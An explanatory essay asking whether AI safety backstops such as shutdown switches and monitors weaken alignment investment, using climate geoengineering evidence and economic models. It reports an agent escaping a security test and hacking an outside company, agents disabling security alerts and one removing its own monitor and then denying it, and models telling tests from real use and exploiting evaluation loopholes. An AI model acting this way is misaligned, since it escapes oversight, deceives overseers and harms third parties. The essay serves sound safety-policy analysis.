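# Do AI safety backstops weaken investment in alignment?

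## What backstops are and why they might displace alignment work

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. A backstop is a measure that limits harm after alignment has failed. For example, someone might shut the system down, a monitor might catch what it is doing, or a government might order its developer to stop. Backstops are appealing because nobody yet knows how to make alignment reliable. But once developers, funders, lawmakers or the public know that a backstop exists, or expect to have one soon, they may do less to get alignment right.

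For two decades, climate researchers have debated whether proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight have the same side effect, and they have run experiments to test it. No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist as of December 2026. Anyone judging an AI backstop therefore relies on the climate evidence, and each inference from climate to AI needs its own justification.

### Shutdown, monitoring and emergency powers

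OpenAI's statement *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two of the three kinds of backstop, shutdown and monitoring. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through tasks by itself) escaped from a security test, and the company immediately paused the frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI now also runs detectors on the internal activity of its stronger models. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

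The third kind of backstop is emergency government power. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and their developer had to disable both for every customer to comply, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order is an imperfect example because Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a trick by which users get around a model's safeguards, which is misuse by people rather than a model pursuing the wrong aims. It was also short-lived. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin to return on 1 July. Powers aimed more directly at dangerous models are still proposals, such as a California plan that would let the state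 order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026).

*Primary effort* is work that prevents the failure itself, which means alignment for AI and emission cuts for climate. The *catch rate* of a backstop is the share of failures it stops before they do serious harm. With a catch rate of 90 percent, one failure in ten gets through, so preventing a failure averts, on average, only a tenth of the serious harm it would avert without the backstop. This gives even a conscientious developer a reason to spend less on prevention. Economists have modeled when that reason is a good one.

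### Why critics feared research on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it without lowering greenhouse gas levels. The best-known proposal is to spread fine particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have briefly cooled the planet in much the same way. In *Green Moral Hazards*, a history of American arguments about technical fixes, Wagner and Zizzamia (2021) write that the method "merely masks the problem of excess carbon". The carbon dioxide stays in the air, so if the particles ever stopped going up, the suppressed warming would return quickly, which climate researchers call *termination shock*.

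The critics feared that researching or even discussing solar geoengineering, as well as using it, would weaken emission cuts. Wagner and Merk, in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* (2019), a brief for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements, suggest this fear may be the single most important reason scientists treated the subject as taboo until the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006.

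One reason for the concern is that money and political will are finite, so a remedy that looks cheap will draw both away from the slow work of replacing fossil fuels. Another is a general suspicion of technical fixes, which is much older than the climate debate. Alvin Weinberg, the nuclear physicist who made the case for the "technological fix" in 1966, conceded that such fixes tend to replace one social problem with another and can at best buy time. A third reason is that some parties want delay. Wagner and Merk think fossil-fuel interests would "surely" use solar geoengineering as another excuse to lobby against emission cuts. This prediction is plausible, but their brief supports it with little more than a reference to a 2008 article by the American politician Newt Gingrich. Researchers use the term *mitigation deterrence* for cases where institutions delay or reduce emission cuts because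 they count on a later technical remedy.

Wagner and Merk still want the research to go ahead. They point out that people raised the same alarm about health insurance, condoms, seat belts and Benjamin Franklin's fire brigade in Philadelphia, and that all four reduced death and suffering anyway. The comparison shows that a backstop can be worth having even if it makes people somewhat careless. It gives weaker support for a backstop against catastrophe, because a careless driver who relies on a seat belt endangers only a few people at a time. The biologist Barry Commoner made this objection in 1976, when advocates of nuclear power compared reactors with car accidents. Wagner and Zizzamia quote him as seeing no valid comparison between individual tragedies and a device that could kill tens of thousands at once. Neither side quantifies how careless people become.

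If the critics' reasoning applies to AI, a law requiring a shutdown switch could weaken alignment work as soon as it passes, before anyone knows whether the switch works.

### Four effects under one name

People in both fields tend to call all of this "moral hazard". The phrase covers at least four different things, and a finding about one may be very weak evidence about the others.

In its strict sense, *moral hazard* is a term from insurance and requires two parties, one of which takes less care because the other bears the loss. For example, the owner of an insured warehouse skimps on sprinklers because the insurer will pay for fire damage.

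*Crowding out* is a fall in primary effort caused by the presence or promise of a backstop. It can happen without an insurer. A developer that pays for all its own accidents may still move engineers from alignment to monitoring, and this may even be the right decision.

*Risk compensation* is riskier use of a system because someone has made it safer. For example, a developer with good monitoring might release a more capable model than it otherwise would. Wagner and Zizzamia use the term for cases in which the same person chooses both the protection and the risk, such as condom use. Risk compensation can happen without any cut to the alignment budget, so anyone who looks only at spending will miss it.

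*Reverse moral hazard* is a rise in primary effort because news of a backstop signals that the danger is serious. Wagner and Merk call it "crowding in" and compare it to a patient who is frightened into exercising by a first prescription for statins, instead of taking the pills and skipping the gym. Wagner and Zizzamia suggest that solar geoengineering might have this effect because people may think it unworkable, think it crazy and immoral, or hear it as a call for climate action in general. How long the effect lasts probably depends on the reason. People who work harder on emissions because they distrust the backstop could relax once someone shows them that it works, and the same would presumably apply to a well-tested AI monitor.

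A single backstop can also produce all three effects at once. A company might install a monitoring system, then shrink its alignment team (crowding out) and release a stronger model sooner (risk compensation), while voters who read about the monitoring conclude that AI must be dangerous and press for stricter rules (reverse moral hazard). A study that measures only the average change in effort could find no change because two large, opposing effects cancel out.

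Wagner and Merk call "moral hazard" a misnomer for solar geoengineering because there is no second party. The society that would cool the planet is the same one that fails to cut its emissions, so the problem looks more like a lack of self-control. One could reply that today's emitters and the people who will live with the results are not really one party. Wagner and Merk also object that the term makes any trade-off between geoengineering and emissions cuts sound like a moral failing. Wagner and Zizzamia add a qualification that matters more for AI. When a government decides whether to provide or advertise a technical fix, one party is again shielding others from the consequences of their actions, and the insurance meaning of the term comes closer to fitting.

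The term applies to AI whenever the public bears losses that a developer causes. A developer that can count on a publicly funded emergency response, and that pays for only part of the damage when the response comes too late, is in the same position as the warehouse owner. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent that escaped from OpenAI's test in 2026 went on to hack into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the experiment. The incident shows that losses can fall on outsiders, but it is not evidence that OpenAI took less care for that reason, and the company afterwards accepted what it calls "great cost and delays" to its research. Where a developer would bear the whole loss itself, "crowding out" is the accurate term.

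### Whose effort might fall

"Effort" means something different for each of the groups that could slacken:

- For the public, it is support for rules that require alignment work, and how much that support counts at elections.
- For lawmakers, it is the duties they put on developers and the public money they vote for research.
- For funders, such as foundations and government agencies, it is grants.
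- For developers, it is staff, computing power, and the delays they accept before a release.

Most of the climate experiments tested members of the public, and their results can't be assumed to hold for other groups, which know and want different things. A citizen who hears of a new backstop may take it as a warning, while a company that loses money from every month of delay takes the same news as an argument for going faster. Wagner and Merk make this distinction for climate, treating individuals' reactions separately from how vested interests would use the technology.

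Unlike survey respondents, developers also have to divide limited computing power between monitoring and other work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running it. That computing power might come out of alignment experiments or out of products, and surveys of public attitudes won't show which.

Laws do not closely track public alarm either. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, report a poll from September 2026 in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause. Many lawmakers have responded with kill switches, but Klaassen and Frazier complain that it is unclear who would pull them, what they would shut off and when. The public could therefore end up with a backstop and no new requirement on alignment,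 even if no one had become less worried. A legal duty may also keep a developer's effort steady after the public has lost interest.

### How far the climate evidence carries

In both the climate and AI cases, the backstop acts on consequences and leaves the cause in place. It can look quicker than addressing the cause, and some powerful parties would profit from doing less to address it. People may also start to rely on the backstop before anyone has shown that it works. These similarities are reason enough to use the climate findings as a source of hypotheses about AI, but several differences make it risky to assume the effects would be the same size.

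One is that alignment is harder to measure than emissions. Governments count emissions in tonnes, so a shortfall in cuts eventually shows up in the data, regardless of stated intentions. Alignment has no such unit, and the tests used instead are becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Researchers looking for crowding out in AI therefore have to rely on inputs such as money, staff and computing power. These can hold steady while the quality of the work drops, or fall because the work has become more efficient.

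Particles in the stratosphere may work badly, but the planet cannot act against them, whereas a misaligned AI system might act against its backstop. In October 2026, one OpenAI agent switched off security alerts, and another removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it had not, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). OpenAI has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, so the incidents do not prove that models resist oversight, but they do show that an agent can weaken a monitor.

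Because an AI system might resist its backstop, the backstop's catch rate depends partly on alignment work. OpenAI's definition of alignment includes making systems "responsive to human oversight", and a system that lacks this quality is harder to monitor or shut down. If a developer cuts alignment work because its backstop catches 90 percent of failures, the cut may itself push the catch rate below 90 percent. Solar geoengineering has no obvious counterpart to this effect. Higher emissions increase the cooling needed, but they don't produce a system that could evade the intervention. In this respect, the climate case probably understates the danger that backstops will crowd out alignment work.

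AI backstops are also already in use, whereas solar geoengineering at a scale that would cool the planet is still only a proposal. Climate experiments mostly record how people react to an idea, while AI developers have live systems with known costs and a record of alarms. Developers could learn from the failures those systems catch, which might well increase their work on alignment. In addition, a handful of companies do most of the work on frontier models, while nearly everyone produces emissions, so the choices of a few executives may matter far more for alignment than average opinion does.

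### Questions for anyone assessing a backstop

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy: acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Somebody who must approve or design a backstop now is caught in it, and has these questions to work through on partial evidence:

1. Under what conditions would a backstop give a sensible decision-maker reason to reduce primary effort, and by how much?
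2. Do people who learn about solar geoengineering say that they want smaller emission cuts?
3. Do they behave that way when their own money is at stake, or when they have to decide as a group?
4. What experiment would measure the effect for AI? It would need an *equivalence test*, a statistical test that can show an effect to be smaller than a stated size, because a merely non-significant result can't show that.
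5. What do developers and other institutions actually do once they have a backstop, or a promise of one?
6. When a backstop contains a failure, does anyone go on to repair the cause?
7. What happens if the backstop stops working after people have come to depend on it?
8. Which design rules would keep alignment work going alongside the backstop?
9. How much of the answer rests on evidence about AI, and what finding would change it?

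## Working out when a backstop should reduce other effort

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways, besides buying insurance, that people deal with a possible loss. *Self-protection* lowers the chance of the loss, and *self-insurance* lowers its size if it happens. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) gives examples from health. Exercise makes illness less likely, while regular monitoring catches an illness early and makes it milder. In these terms, alignment is self-protection and a backstop is self-insurance.

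Alignment work and backstops usually make each other less valuable. If a failure costs 100, lowering its chance by one percentage point saves 1 on average. If a backstop that catches 90% of failures cuts the average cost of a failure to 10, the same improvement saves only 0.1, so a developer that would have paid 0.5 for it no longer should. Likewise, a monitor is worth little on a system that almost never fails. Ehrlich and Yin prove more generally that when self-protection (lowering the chance of a loss) becomes more productive, people whose market insurance stays the same do more of it and less self-insurance (lowering the size of a loss).

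A backstop does not always reduce other effort. Ehrlich and Becker found that bought insurance and self-protection can be complements, a result that Courbage (2001) calls surprising in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*. This can happen when the insurer sees how careful its customers are and charges careful ones less. A regulator could copy this by giving more freedom to developers with better alignment work, but a shutdown switch that works equally well for careless developers gives them no reason to improve. Financial Protection Forum's *Back to the Future* points out that people may also protect themselves more against disasters when they fear paying insurance premiums and then receiving nothing. A developer that distrusts its own monitor might put more effort into alignment for the same reason.

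### How much effort a backstop displaces

Suppose a developer puts in an amount of alignment effort *a*, which costs *a*. The chance of failure is e^(−a), so each extra unit of effort cuts it by about 63 percent. A failure costs 100, and a free backstop with catch rate *b* makes a share *b* of failures harmless. A developer that bears the whole loss wants to minimize

a + 100(1 − b)e^(−a).

It should add effort until the last unit costs as much as it saves. That happens when 100(1 − b)e^(−a) = 1, which gives a = ln(100(1 − b)).

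With no backstop, the best effort is 4.61, which gives a 1 percent chance of failure and an expected harm of 1. With a catch rate of 0.9, the best effort drops to 2.30 and the chance of failure rises to 10 percent. The backstop catches nine of every ten failures, so expected harm is still 1. If the developer had kept its effort at 4.61, expected harm would have been 0.1.

The developer uses the whole benefit of the backstop to reduce its alignment effort, and safety does not improve. Its combined total of effort and expected harm still falls from 5.61 without the backstop to 3.30 with it, so this choice isn't careless.

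A backstop can leave the developer worse off if it overestimates the catch rate. Suppose it believes the rate is 0.9 when the truth is 0.5. It still chooses an effort of 2.30, but half of its failures get through and expected harm is 5. The total cost is 7.30, which is worse than having no backstop. For a developer that plans on 0.9, the true catch rate has to be above roughly 0.67 for the backstop to be worth having, and any overestimate leaves expected harm higher than it would be without the backstop.

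Moral hazard in the strict sense can lead a developer to the same result without any mistake on its part. Suppose the developer owes compensation of 100 for every failure that does harm, but a law excuses it 80 percent of the time if it has installed an approved shutdown switch. If the switch stops only half of failures, the average failure does harm worth 50 and costs the developer 10. The developer's best effort is again 2.30, and expected harm is again 5.

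Harm stays exactly the same because the formula for the chance of failure assumes that every unit of effort removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If the chance of failure were 1/(1 + a) instead, later units would remove smaller fractions. A catch rate of 0.9 would then cut effort from 9 to 2.16, but expected harm would still fall from 10 to 3.16. If the chance were e^(−a²), later units would remove larger fractions, and the same catch rate would cut effort from 2.49 to 1.91 and raise expected harm from 0.20 to 0.26. The second case might describe a research program whose early results are useless until the later ones arrive, but nobody has measured which curve alignment research follows.

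The result also doesn't hold for a very good backstop. In the original example, effort reaches zero at a catch rate of 0.99, so a better backstop can't reduce it further. Raising the catch rate to 0.999 lowers expected harm to 0.1.

### Backstops that need alignment to work

A misaligned system may evade its monitor, so a fixed catch rate is probably too generous an assumption for AI. Let the catch rate be 0.9(1 − e^(−a)) instead. It is zero with no alignment effort and approaches 0.9 as effort grows. The developer now minimizes

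a + 10e^(−a) + 90e^(−2a).

The best effort is 2.96, where the catch rate is 0.85 and expected harm is 0.76. So effort falls by much less than it did with the fixed catch rate, and harm goes down. The developer now has a reason to raise effort past 2.30, because each unit makes failures rarer and also helps the backstop catch the ones that still happen.

The developer has to know that its effort also affects the catch rate, though. If it treats the catch rate as fixed at 0.9, it chooses an effort level of 2.30, the actual catch rate is 0.81, and expected harm is 1.9.

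| Case | Effort | Chance of failure | True catch rate | Expected harm | Effort plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 4.61 | 1% | 0 | 1.00 | 5.61 |
| Fixed catch rate, known | 2.30 | 10% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3.30 |
| Developer believes 0.9 | 2.30 | 10% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 7.30 |
| Catch rate depends on effort, known | 2.96 | 5% | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.72 |
| Catch rate depends on effort, ignored | 2.30 | 10% | 0.81 | 1.90 | 4.20 |

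The developer would still prefer the fixed backstop, which costs it 3.30 in total, compared with 3.72 for the one that depends on alignment. The public might prefer the second backstop, provided the developer understands it.

### When safety work leads to riskier systems

So far the developer has been building the same system throughout. The economist Philip Trammell has modeled risk compensation, where it doesn't.

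In Trammell's model, other people do an amount *S* of safety work, and a lab then chooses the capability *C* of the system it deploys. The chance of surviving the deployment is e^(−*C*/*S*). The lab's payoff is *C* + *k* if everyone survives and zero otherwise. The constant *k* is the value the lab puts on a world without advanced AI, compared with a catastrophe, so it is positive for anyone who would rather have no such AI than be killed by it.

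The lab chooses capability C to maximize its chance of survival, e^(−C/S), multiplied by its payoff, C + k. As capability increases, the payoff rises at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and the chance of survival falls at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops adding capability when the two rates are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, it deploys nothing.

When k = 1 and S = 2, the lab chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or 61 percent. If safety work doubles to S = 4, the lab raises C to 3. Its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, but the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. If the lab had kept C at 1, survival would have risen to 78 percent. When k = 0, the lab chooses C = S, and the chance of survival stays at 37 percent regardless of the amount of safety work.

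Rational people can respond to safety by becoming less safe. Trammell's explanation is that safety work reduces the risk to survival from each step up in capability, so people choose more capability. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

The model can represent a backstop as a reduction in the exponent. If the backstop catches nine-tenths of the failures that would otherwise accumulate as capability grows, the effect is the same as multiplying S by ten. With k = 1 and an initial S of 2, the lab would raise C from 1 to 19, and survival would fall from 61 to 39 percent.

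This alarming result depends on several assumptions. One is that the backstop protects less as systems become more capable. Suppose instead that there is only one opportunity for failure and that the backstop stops 90 percent of failures at any level of capability. The chance of survival could then never drop below 90 percent, however reckless the lab became. Such a backstop is hard to believe in for AI, because more capable systems are presumably better at getting around it, but a lab might believe it had one.

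Another assumption is that capability can grow without limit. If the lab can't usefully go beyond C = 3, then with k = 1, survival still falls from 61 to 47 percent as S goes from 2 to 4, but it rises to 69 percent at S = 8 and 83 percent at S = 16. Safety work lowers survival until the lab reaches the capability ceiling, then raises it. Trammell thinks this U-shape is typical when there is a ceiling, and that aviation followed it. Airlines today would gain very little by flying recklessly, so better safety no longer leads them to take more risk.

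The lab's knowledge matters less here than in the crowding-out example, at least for the direction of the effect. If the lab always overestimates the safety work done by a factor of two, it chooses C = 2S − k. Survival at S = 4 then falls from 47 percent to 17 percent, but more safety work still lowers survival when k is positive and raises it when k is negative.

### Whether labs are holding anything back

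One critic of the model objected that it depends on labs showing "meaningful restraint", and that they weren't. A lab already going as fast as it can has no caution to give up, so safety work makes it safer. The critic added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which should make reckless outliers rarer.

Trammell largely accepted this, replying that current systems were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were holding capability only a little below what labs would otherwise choose. But that could change once a system could bring enormous benefits and carried a large risk. Labs would then have a strong reason to hold back, and safety work could remove that reason.

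The labs have more restraint to lose now than they did when the two had this exchange. After its agent escaped in the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused research runs and accepted delays. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival companies voiced support. None of this shows how far below full speed the labs are running. If they are still close to full speed, Trammell's mechanism is still weak.

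### What rivals change

A lab with competitors has two further reasons to use a safety gain to move faster. It may win the market, and it would bear only part of the harm from any disaster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model, built with the political scientist Robert Trager, in which a breakthrough makes every company's systems safer at a given level of performance. The companies then take more risk to outdo each other, which can cancel the gain. As in Trammell's model, they stop taking on more risk once they reach a level of performance that is too costly to exceed, so a small improvement may achieve nothing even though a large one would make the systems safer.

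Modeling Cooperation and Trammell disagree about whether the loss can exceed the gain. Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely" in practice, because its model requires both a safety improvement that carries over to all levels of performance and a particular rule for who wins. Trammell expects it whenever labs value life without AI and are far below their ceiling. Much of the difference depends on how well a safety measure scales. Trammell's formula assumes that it scales, since doubling S lets a lab double C at the same risk. A well-informed lab could not expect that from a monitor tuned to today's models.

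*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much computing power to put into capability research, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. If they race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, they take 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. If they race but must each devote 25 percent of their computing power to safety, up from 5 percent, the chance falls only to 53.6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are judgments taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between cases is more useful than any single number.

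In Gan's model, a lab waits because another month of safety research would remove some of the danger. A backstop that reduced all dangers by the same proportion would make that month less valuable, so by the same logic labs would speed up.

Fudenberg and Koh's model separates the effect of a backstop from the effect of alignment more sharply. Two firms advance their capabilities while a safety threshold, standing for alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed. There is no risk until the leading firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time. The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with the threshold. Which they do depends on the hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes once they are past it. In the simplest version the hazard is constant, and there are two cutoffs:

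- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Here *g* is the speed of the threshold as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them. Between the cutoffs, either outcome is possible.

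If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 1.2, two firms that start level at the threshold can keep pace with it forever and run no risk. A backstop that catches 90 percent of disasters cuts the hazard to 0.12, which is below the lower cutoff, so pacing collapses. If the firms then race forever, disaster comes more slowly than if they raced without the backstop, but it is eventually certain. Faster alignment research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g to 0.95 lowers the cutoffs to 0.05 and 0.1, so the firms can pace again even at a hazard of 0.12.

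Fudenberg and Koh don't model a backstop, so treating one as a cut in the hazard is an inference. That treatment suits a monitor that misses some failures. A backstop that made systems completely safe up to a certain capability would be more like a higher threshold, and wouldn't undermine pacing in the same way.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both said they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), presents a model in which firms have this preference only when the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing. When the risk is low, each firm continues whatever the other does. A backstop that both firms trusted could therefore remove their reason for wanting an agreement to pause.

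More competitors probably reduce safety effort further. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which each firm gives a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. A backstop's effect may also depend on how firms use the resources it frees. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that when identical rivals get cheaper computing power, safety falls if systems become sufficiently harder to make safe as their performance rises. Computing power freed from alignment work could plausibly have the same effect.

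All of these models assume that firms calculate well, and there is only a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A backstop might therefore tempt firms that are behind to cut other safety work more than it tempts the leaders, though the experiment didn't include a backstop.

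### Cars and racing cars

The best-known evidence on risk compensation comes from driving. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. Four decades later, in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman thinks you should belt*, he called the study "primitive" and said he would make an undergraduate redo it. He maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and argue about the size of the response. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests had found some offsetting behavior but relied on aggregate data, which can't show whether the drivers who got the safer cars were the ones who became reckless.

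Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used race-by-race data from NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, and found that a major safety rule led to more accidents and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Russell Sobel, who studied NASCAR with Todd Nesbit, expected safer cars to bring more accidents but fewer injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007). *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average, which suggests that riskier driving cancelled out their benefit.

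Racing drivers resemble AI labs more than commuters do, because a small gain in speed can decide who wins. But a driver who misjudges the risk gets hurt and finds out within seconds. A lab may learn of its mistake much later, and others may suffer most of the damage, as the spectators and pit crews did. These studies also measure only risk compensation, so they can't show whether a developer with a good monitor would cut its alignment budget.

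### When less effort is the right choice

It is efficient for a backstop to crowd out other safety effort when the developer pays for the harm it causes, knows the backstop's true catch rate, and doesn't use the savings to build something more dangerous. Under those conditions, a regulator who forced effort back up from 2.30 to 4.61 would spend 2.30 to reduce expected harm by 0.9, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

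Partial liability is a problem with or without a backstop. In the first worked example, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm stops its alignment work when expected harm is 4, four times the efficient level, whether the catch rate is 0 or 0.9. A backstop makes this worse when it shields the developer more than it shields the public, as with the law that excuses owners of a shutdown switch. Rivalry does harm in another way, because labs that each use their backstops sensibly may still end up in a race that none of them wanted.

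Overestimating the catch rate did the most damage of the errors in the worked examples, and it is easy to do when models can distinguish tests from real use. A developer that is unsure of the rate should plan on the average of the rates it thinks possible, because expected harm is proportional to the share of failures that get through. If 0.9 and 0.1 seem equally likely, it should plan on 0.5. Its best effort is then 3.91, so the backstop justifies cutting alignment work by about 15 percent, compared with half for a proven catch rate of 0.9.

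## Reading the surveys on solar geoengineering

Most citizens will never calculate how much effort a backstop makes worthwhile, so experiments are a better guide to their reactions than economic models. In most solar geoengineering experiments, researchers recruit a thousand or more people, pick some at random to read a short text about the technique, and then ask everyone how strongly they support emission cuts. Because the readers are picked at random, if the gap between the two groups is too large to be luck, the reading must have caused it. Lower support among readers is called crowding out, and higher support is called reverse moral hazard.

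The design works best when people don't already know about the technique, and most still don't. *Fast, cheap, and imperfect?* (Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner, 2018) reports that nearly 57 percent of 1,000 Americans polled in 2016 were not at all familiar with solar geoengineering. The Centre for Future Generations' *What Europeans think about solar radiation modification* cites a 2025 study in which 75 percent of Austrian respondents had not heard of it.

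### Surveys that found no fall

Fairbrother (2016), in *Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science*, tested a nationally representative sample in Britain. A brief introduction to solar geoengineering did not change most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy or their trust in climate science. It raised trust only among political conservatives who answered the tax question first. Fairbrother takes this as partial support for the theory that conservatives distrust climate science because they dislike the regulation that seems to follow from it.

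Dan Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project at Yale reported that, in an experiment in Britain and the United States, hearing about geoengineering reduced the disagreement between cultural groups over climate science. The project found no support for the moral hazard hypothesis. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the experiment's text presented geoengineering as certain and cheap. People who trust the science more may also still not want to pay for emission cuts.

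In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) asked 1,571 US adults in June 2020 how they would vote if Congress held a referendum on a carbon tax of $15 per ton. The tax would cost the average person $10 a month, and the revenue would go to clean energy, clean air and water, and local communities. Half of the respondents had first read an illustrated summary of solar geoengineering. Of those, 68.7 percent said they would vote for the tax, compared with 65.5 percent of the rest.

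If the summary had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in six (p = 0.172). Cherry and colleagues then adjusted for education, age, worldview and several opinions, which raised the estimate to 3.5 points and lowered p to 0.040. They base their conclusion that the information increased support on this adjusted result.

| Respondents | Support without the summary | Support with it | Adjusted difference |
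|---|---|---|---|
| All | 65.5% | 68.7% | +3.5 points (p = 0.040) |
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% | +6.9 points (p = 0.001) |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% | −1.4 points (p = 0.622) |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% | +6.1 points (p = 0.006) |
| Individualist | 47.0% | 46.7% | +0.4 points (p = 0.892) |

The table classifies each person twice, by whether they favor clear social ranks (hierarchical) or oppose them (egalitarian), and by whether they put self-sufficiency (individualist) or the group (communitarian) first. The whole increase comes from egalitarians and communitarians, about 80 percent of whom supported the tax anyway. The difference between the egalitarian and hierarchical effects is probably not due to chance (published p-value about 0.02), but the difference between the communitarian and individualist effects could easily be (about 0.12).

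The adjustment is a weak point because it holds constant two opinions that respondents gave after half of them had read the summary: how well the tax would work and how much it would hurt their local economy. If the summary changed those opinions, the adjustment hides part of its effect and compares groups that random assignment no longer makes comparable. The raw comparison is safer. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 1.4 points to a rise of about 7.8, which is good evidence against a large fall but only weak evidence for a rise. The other half of the sample read nothing in place of the summary, so Cherry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of reading more text.

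In *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support for Emissions*, Antoan, Chiang and colleagues (2025) made the same criticism of the adjustment and designed their study to avoid it. They registered their analysis plan in advance and measured every control variable before anyone read a message. In April 2024 they showed 2,509 US residents an explanation of how carbon emissions warm the planet, then randomly assigned them to one of four groups. The first group read nothing more, the second read a message saying that cutting emissions is essential and explaining how to do it, the third read a balanced account of spreading particles in the stratosphere, and the fourth read both messages. Everyone then rated eight policies, including a carbon tax, stricter fuel standards and an international treaty.

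Reading both messages raised average support by only 0.053 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average), with p = 0.099, which implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.12. The estimate for the geoengineering message alone was also positive. If it was about as precise, a fall in support of more than about 0.06 standard deviations is unlikely. That is about 3 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no vote, which could decide a close referendum but is much smaller than the collapse in support that critics of geoengineering research feared.

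Antoan and colleagues could not confirm the pattern that Cherry and colleagues found. They estimated a slightly negative effect for liberals and a slightly positive one for everyone else. Support rose by about 0.12 standard deviations among people who began with little or no concern about global warming. None of these differences between groups was statistically significant at the usual threshold, though two came close. The two surveys would lead to opposite predictions about which voters would treat an AI backstop as a warning.

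### Surveys that found a fall

In *Framing of Geoengineering Affects Support for Climate Change Mitigation*, Raimi, Maki and colleagues (2019) gave a US sample several descriptions of geoengineering. When the text oversold it as a major solution, in language such as "we wouldn't have to do much more", readers worried less about climate change and became less supportive of emission cuts. This effect was not limited to conservatives. Describing geoengineering as one small part of the answer was less likely to have this effect.

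Raimi and colleagues also tried a text that presented geoengineering as disastrous, and support for emission cuts fell again. If fear of a backstop makes people work harder on prevention, this text should have raised support the most, since its readers did see geoengineering as riskier. Perhaps the text made the whole problem look hopeless, or made readers suspicious of climate policy in general, but the experiment doesn't show which.

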